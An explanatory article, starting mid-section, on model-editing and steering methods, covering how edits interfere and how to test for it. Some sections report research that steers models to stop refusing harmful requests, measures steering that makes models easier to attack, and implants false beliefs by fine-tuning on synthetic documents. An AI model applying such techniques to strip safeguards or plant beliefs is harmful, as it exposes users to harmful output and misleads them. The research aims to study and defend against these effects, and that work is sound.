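AlphaEdit instead requires an update ΔW to send every protected key a to zero. Ikram and colleagues prove that any such update is also flat, meaning that the curvature matrix G sends it to zero. By the chain rule, the update changes the model's output to first order by J′ΔWa, where J′ is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the edited layer's output. This change is zero for every protected key because ΔWa = 0. If v is the vector formed from the entries of ΔWᵀ, it follows that vᵀGv = 0, and since G has no negative eigenvalues,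 Gv = 0. The null space of the activations therefore lies inside the null space of the curvature.

The reverse isn't true, because J′ can send a nonzero change to zero. Suppose a layer returns (3, 3) for a protected input, and the rest of the network applies ReLU and adds the two entries, giving 6. An update that changes the layer's output to (4, 2) leaves the final result at 6. AlphaEdit rules out this update, but the Gauss–Newton matrix has zero curvature along it. Exact orthogonality to the activations is therefore stricter than necessary to preserve the model's output.

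Zero-change protection holds for updates of any size, but flatness is a local property, so its protection can fail for larger updates. Making the same update five times larger changes the layer's output to (8, −2), which ReLU turns into (8, 0), and the sum rises to 8. The theorem compares exact null spaces, while both methods use approximate ones in practice. In CrispEdit's main experiments, edits were free to change directions accounting for 10% to 30% of the estimated curvature.

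The full matrix G is too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it for each layer from two smaller matrices. One describes which input directions the layer uses, and the other describes which output directions affect the model's predictions. The curvature of a connection between an input direction and an output direction is the product of their strengths. Suppose a layer has two input directions with strengths 1 and 0.01 and two output directions with the same strengths. The four connections then have curvatures of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.02, CrispEdit can change three connections, while a method that uses only input strengths can change two.

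### CrispEdit compared with AlphaEdit

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from each of three datasets. They let the edited model write its answers freely and had another model grade them, which is a harder test than comparing the probabilities of given answers. CrispEdit learns all the edits together, while CrispEdit-Seq learns them in batches of 100 and adds each batch to the protected set. The table shows the share of correct answers with and without a short instruction accompanying the question, followed by scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The unedited model scored 69.5 on MMLU and 73.5 on GSM8K.

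| Dataset | Method | With instruction | Question alone | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1% | 72.8% | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5% | 39.1% | 67.9 | 73.0 |
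| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7% | 40.8% | 69.2 | 73.0 |

Both versions of CrispEdit preserved general abilities almost completely, unlike AlphaEdit. The results for the edits themselves are mixed. AlphaEdit did better on two of the three datasets when the question was asked on its own, by as much as 45 points. CrispEdit-Seq is the fairer comparison because it makes its edits in sequence, as AlphaEdit does. AlphaEdit beat it on both kinds of question for CounterFact and WikiBigEdit.

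After 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit answered 77.4% of questions correctly with the instruction and scored 71.0 on GSM8K. AlphaEdit fell to 0.3% and 0, much as it did in the experiments with BetaEdit. The test included only the version of CrispEdit that learns all the edits together.

Edits still interfered with closely related facts, as in the experiments with null-space editing. In a separate CounterFact test that compared answer probabilities, specificity fell from 89.4% to 69.1% with AlphaEdit and to 55.2% with CrispEdit. CrispEdit also preserved less in a smaller model. After the ZsRE edits, Qwen2.5 1.5B kept its mathematics score, but its instruction-following score dropped from 48.3 to 32.8.

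The projection contributes to CrispEdit's results. Without it, the same kind of fine-tuning on ZsRE gave 46.8% correct answers with the instruction and lowered GSM8K to 50.0. A projection computed from only 100 text samples raised these figures to 74.2% and 75.0. But MMLU was 69.3 even without a projection, far above AlphaEdit's 52.7, so some of the difference between the two methods must come from how they make edits rather than from which directions they protect.

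In a smaller experiment, Ikram and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing, varying only the directions used for the projection. Projections based on the Hessian or the Gauss–Newton matrix gave a better tradeoff between the two tasks than a projection based on activations, like Adam-NSCL's. The network was small enough for them to recompute the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, which also limited the effect of rotation.

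For the language models, CrispEdit computes the curvature of the loss on Wikipedia text only once. It also projects the gradient before passing it to Adam. In Chavan and colleagues' test, doing this left 69% of the weight change in protected directions. CrispEdit's edits may therefore stray from the flat directions more than the theory assumes. Projecting Adam's step instead would be a simple way to test how much that matters.

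## How to test whether two edits interfere

Angles and curvature can predict interference only under assumptions that are hard to check in a large model. A direct test compares the model's behavior with neither edit, with each edit alone and with both.

### The four conditions

Suppose the library staff from the opening section also want their chatbot to keep borrowing records private. They decide that neither edit may lower the chatbot's score on any other behavior by more than 5 points. The table shows made-up scores, each the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot behaves as described.

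| Behavior | No edit | Correction only | Politeness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right Sunday closing time | 10 | 90 | 10 | 89 |
| Answers politely | 40 | 41 | 85 | 84 |
| Keeps borrowing records private | 98 | 96 | 95 | 71 |

Each edit passes its own test, since the correction lowers the privacy score by 2 points and the politeness edit lowers it by 3. If these effects added up, the score with both edits would be 93. It is 71, so the interaction, by the earlier formula, is 71 − 96 − 95 + 98 = −22 points. Both edits still work as intended when combined, so staff who checked only closing times and politeness would miss the privacy failure.

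The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Percentages have little room to change near 0 and 100, so some researchers add effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. For privacy, adding log-odds predicts a score of about 90 instead of 93. The pair fails on either scale, but a small interaction can appear on only one of them.

Sampling error matters more here than in a before-and-after test because the interaction combines four measurements. With 50 conversations per condition, the margin of error for the −22 would be about 16 points. With 500, it would be about 5. Using the same prompts in all four conditions usually narrows the margin further.

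*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* extends the formula to larger groups, but the number of conditions doubles with each added edit. Three edits need eight conditions and ten need 1,024. Testing ten edits only individually and in pairs takes 56 conditions but could miss a failure that requires three edits at once.

### Controls

Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so a tester needs to know how much damage comes from size alone. Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit measures this. The random vector is also a useful comparison when testing orthogonality, because it is already nearly orthogonal to any protected direction.

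Random directions can also have large effects. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measures how far steering at five strengths moved a small model's next-token predictions. The change grew from 0.019 to 0.303 with the steering vector and from 0.011 to 0.181 with random vectors of the same size. The random vectors therefore produced more than half as much change as the steering vector.

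An orthogonal edit also needs to be compared with an equally strong edit that lacks the constraint, because weaker edits tend to have smaller side effects, whatever their direction. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making trait directions strictly orthogonal reduced the dependencies between them but also made steering much less effective. Suppose an original vector raises politeness by 40 points and lowers privacy by 6, while its orthogonal version raises politeness by 20 and lowers privacy by 3. If the original, scaled down to the same 20-point gain in politeness, also lowers privacy by 3, orthogonality has provided no benefit. The experiment with image adapters used ordinary dropout as this kind of control.

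Testing several strengths can reveal interactions that a single strength would miss. For the ReLU neuron from the earlier example, the two edits don't interact at half their original size, but the interaction is 0.5 at the original size and 1.5 at twice that size. In the context-grounding study, the model's recall of facts hardly changed at the three lower strengths but dipped at the two higher ones.

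Scoring fixed answers can make an edited model look better than it is. Many tests of knowledge editing use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of an answer before testing each next token. If the answer is "half past five", the model gets credit for "five" after reading "half past", even if it would have started the answer differently. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored lower when models wrote their own answers, and that the weaker methods lost more. Fixed answers could therefore hide an interaction, since the model with both edits is likely to be the most damaged of the four. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure.

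The choice of prompts matters too, because two behaviors that nearly always occur together are hard to tell apart. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but hardly any of its training examples registered as warm but not sycophantic. Orthogonalizing the vectors made the results clearer but didn't make up for the missing examples.

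Testing many behaviors creates false alarms. If an edit affects none of 60 behaviors, testing each one at the usual 5% significance level will still flag about three. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) deals with this by comparing free responses to matched prompts and limiting the expected share of reported findings that are false.

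### The test applied to merged models

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) uses the four conditions to study weight edits. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on separate tasks, scaled the weight changes to the same size, and added them in pairs at strengths from 0 to 1.2. For each pair, they predicted the merged model's next-token scores by adding up the two edits' separate effects. They measured interaction as the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, as a percentage of how far the merged model had moved from the original.

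The interaction was about 0.4% when they combined a code update with a random one, 2.5% with a mathematics update, and 8.5% with a safety update. It was highest, at 9.3%, for two updates from separate training runs on the same task. They caution that this figure partly reflects moving twice as far in one direction.

The result also depended on the prompts. Code and safety interacted more than code and mathematics did, by 6.0 points on code prompts and 7.6 points on general instructions, but by only 0.1 points on mathematics problems.

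Even prompt formatting could hide the difference between the two pairs. On 60 public code prompts, the gap was 0.3 points with the template used for fine-tuning, 6.9 points with plain text, and 12.5 points with a chat template not used in training. Developers who test a merged model only in its training format could easily miss an interaction between the updates.

In a follow-up study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) traced much of this to the percentage itself. The training template greatly increased each update's individual effect, so the interaction became small by comparison. Reporting the absolute interaction as well would avoid this problem.

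Zhu also examined merged models whose performance had collapsed. Removing the interaction from their activations repaired none of the damage, which came from the separate effects of the updates. A test should therefore report each edit's side effects alongside the interaction. Numerical precision also matters, because the formula subtracts nearly equal activations. In one layer-by-layer estimate with 16-bit numbers, 75% to 90% of the apparent interaction was rounding error.

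### What tests of single edits have found

Most large studies test one edit at a time and measure its side effects. They don't test whether orthogonality reduces those side effects, because they don't compare edits that are orthogonal to other behaviors with equally strong edits that aren't. But they show how many behaviors a test may need to cover.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations, while CAA, PCA and LAT add one. The researchers steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias and, as an attacker might, to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used 18 datasets to measure nine areas of behavior.

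The side effects, called entanglement, are measured as the square root of the average squared change outside the target area, so a gain of 6 points on one dataset and a loss of 6 on another give a score of 6 instead of canceling out. Social behaviors, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgments changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%.

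Some individual changes were much larger. Social behaviors worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusal reduced accuracy on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political views by up to 25% to the right and another's by up to 28% to the left.

The standard setup discarded steering settings that changed predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases reduced entanglement again, but no setup eliminated it.

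DIM, a form of directional ablation, leaves activation components orthogonal to the ablated direction unchanged, yet steering refusal with it affected nearly every other area Siu and colleagues tested. They did not trace the causes, so their results don't show whether the other behaviors already overlapped with the refusal direction or whether later layers mixed them.

Side effects can also differ between versions of a model. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 study of social bias, found that steering pretrained models suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores did not show the difference. The study's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations vary more unevenly across directions, which would entangle unrelated behaviors.

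Ong, Sim and colleagues came closer to testing the geometric argument in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They steered about 50 behaviors in each of three models, at five strengths, and measured the effects on 67 behaviors in freely generated text. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

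The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever vector is used to steer, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not predict that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

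Ong and colleagues improved their forecasts by accounting for the later layers. They used ordinary text to estimate a matrix W, which maps a change at the steered layer to the resulting change at a later layer, and a probe r for each behavior at that later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is then rᵀWv instead of rᵀv. For the largest predicted effects, it gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Even a rough linear model of the later layers can therefore be more informative than checking for orthogonality at the steered layer.

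### Removing the safety cost of a steering vector

Steering toward a harmless goal can make a model easier to attack. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that they could largely remove this cost by making the vector orthogonal to one well-chosen direction. They replaced the steering vector v with

v* = v − r̂r̂ᵀv

and learned the unit vector r̂ by training. The training objective rewards refusals of harmful requests, with limits on how much the steering effect may change and how many harmless requests the model may refuse.

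The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviors (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven attack scenarios.

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

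Making the vector orthogonal to the standard refusal direction helped only modestly. With the learned direction, attacks succeeded about as often as they did without steering, or less often, and the vectors still had 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack not used in training. The model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous at most about 4 points more often than it did with the original vectors.

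Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable component of the vector. But the projection can also add something that v lacked. If v = (10, 0) and r̂ = (0.1, 0.995), then v* is about (9.9, −1), so the second coordinate is no longer zero. The training might therefore have found a small protective addition instead of a harmful component to remove.

Neither account works if the effect on safety is linear, because a correction that improves safety when researchers add it should then reduce safety when they subtract it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correction lowered attack success in all seven scenarios whether they added or subtracted it. This is good evidence that a small correction can restore safety, but the result depended on training with the whole model, including its nonlinear layers.

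It also concerns one steering vector at a time. *OPIUM* (2026), which optimizes vectors for a similar purpose, leaves open whether several can be applied together without interfering. The four-condition test would show whether they can.

### When an edit should affect other answers

A test also has to allow for changes that should follow from an edit. If the library now closes at five on Sundays instead of six, the chatbot should also change its answer about returning a book at half past five. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects. For instance, changing the team that Lionel Messi plays for may also change his league and country of residence, but not who his mother is.

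Their benchmark checks six things. The first three are whether the model can draw logical conclusions from the new fact, combine it with facts about the new answer, and combine it with facts about a different subject. The fourth is whether the edit carries over to other names for the same subject. The last two are whether the model still gives other correct answers to the same question (such as a person's existing siblings) and still recalls unrelated facts about the subject.

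The evaluation counted only successful edits, and only questions the model already had the knowledge to work out. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged only 38% to 66% across the models. Stating the new fact in the prompt did better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA.

The edits often failed to carry over to the logical conclusions of the new fact, and they also disrupted unrelated facts about the same subject. In GPT-2, the editing methods averaged 27% to 39% on logical conclusions and 34% to 39% on unrelated facts. Cohen and colleagues found that when ROME edits failed, the model had kept its old answer in only 20% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a different wrong answer.

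Zero-change protection can prevent a correct ripple effect. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas. The answer to a question about Nicholas's siblings should change too, but if that question is among the protected inputs, the model is guaranteed to give its old answer.

Later work found that an edit can succeed without changing how the model uses the fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Edits made with AlphaEdit mostly did not carry over to these tasks. The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because the researchers had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits to use it.

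Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the false fact were true often did carry over, although facts that contradicted basic science remained fragile. As a side effect, the model tended to mention the false fact in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding an equal number of ordinary web documents and marking the synthetic ones with a tag.
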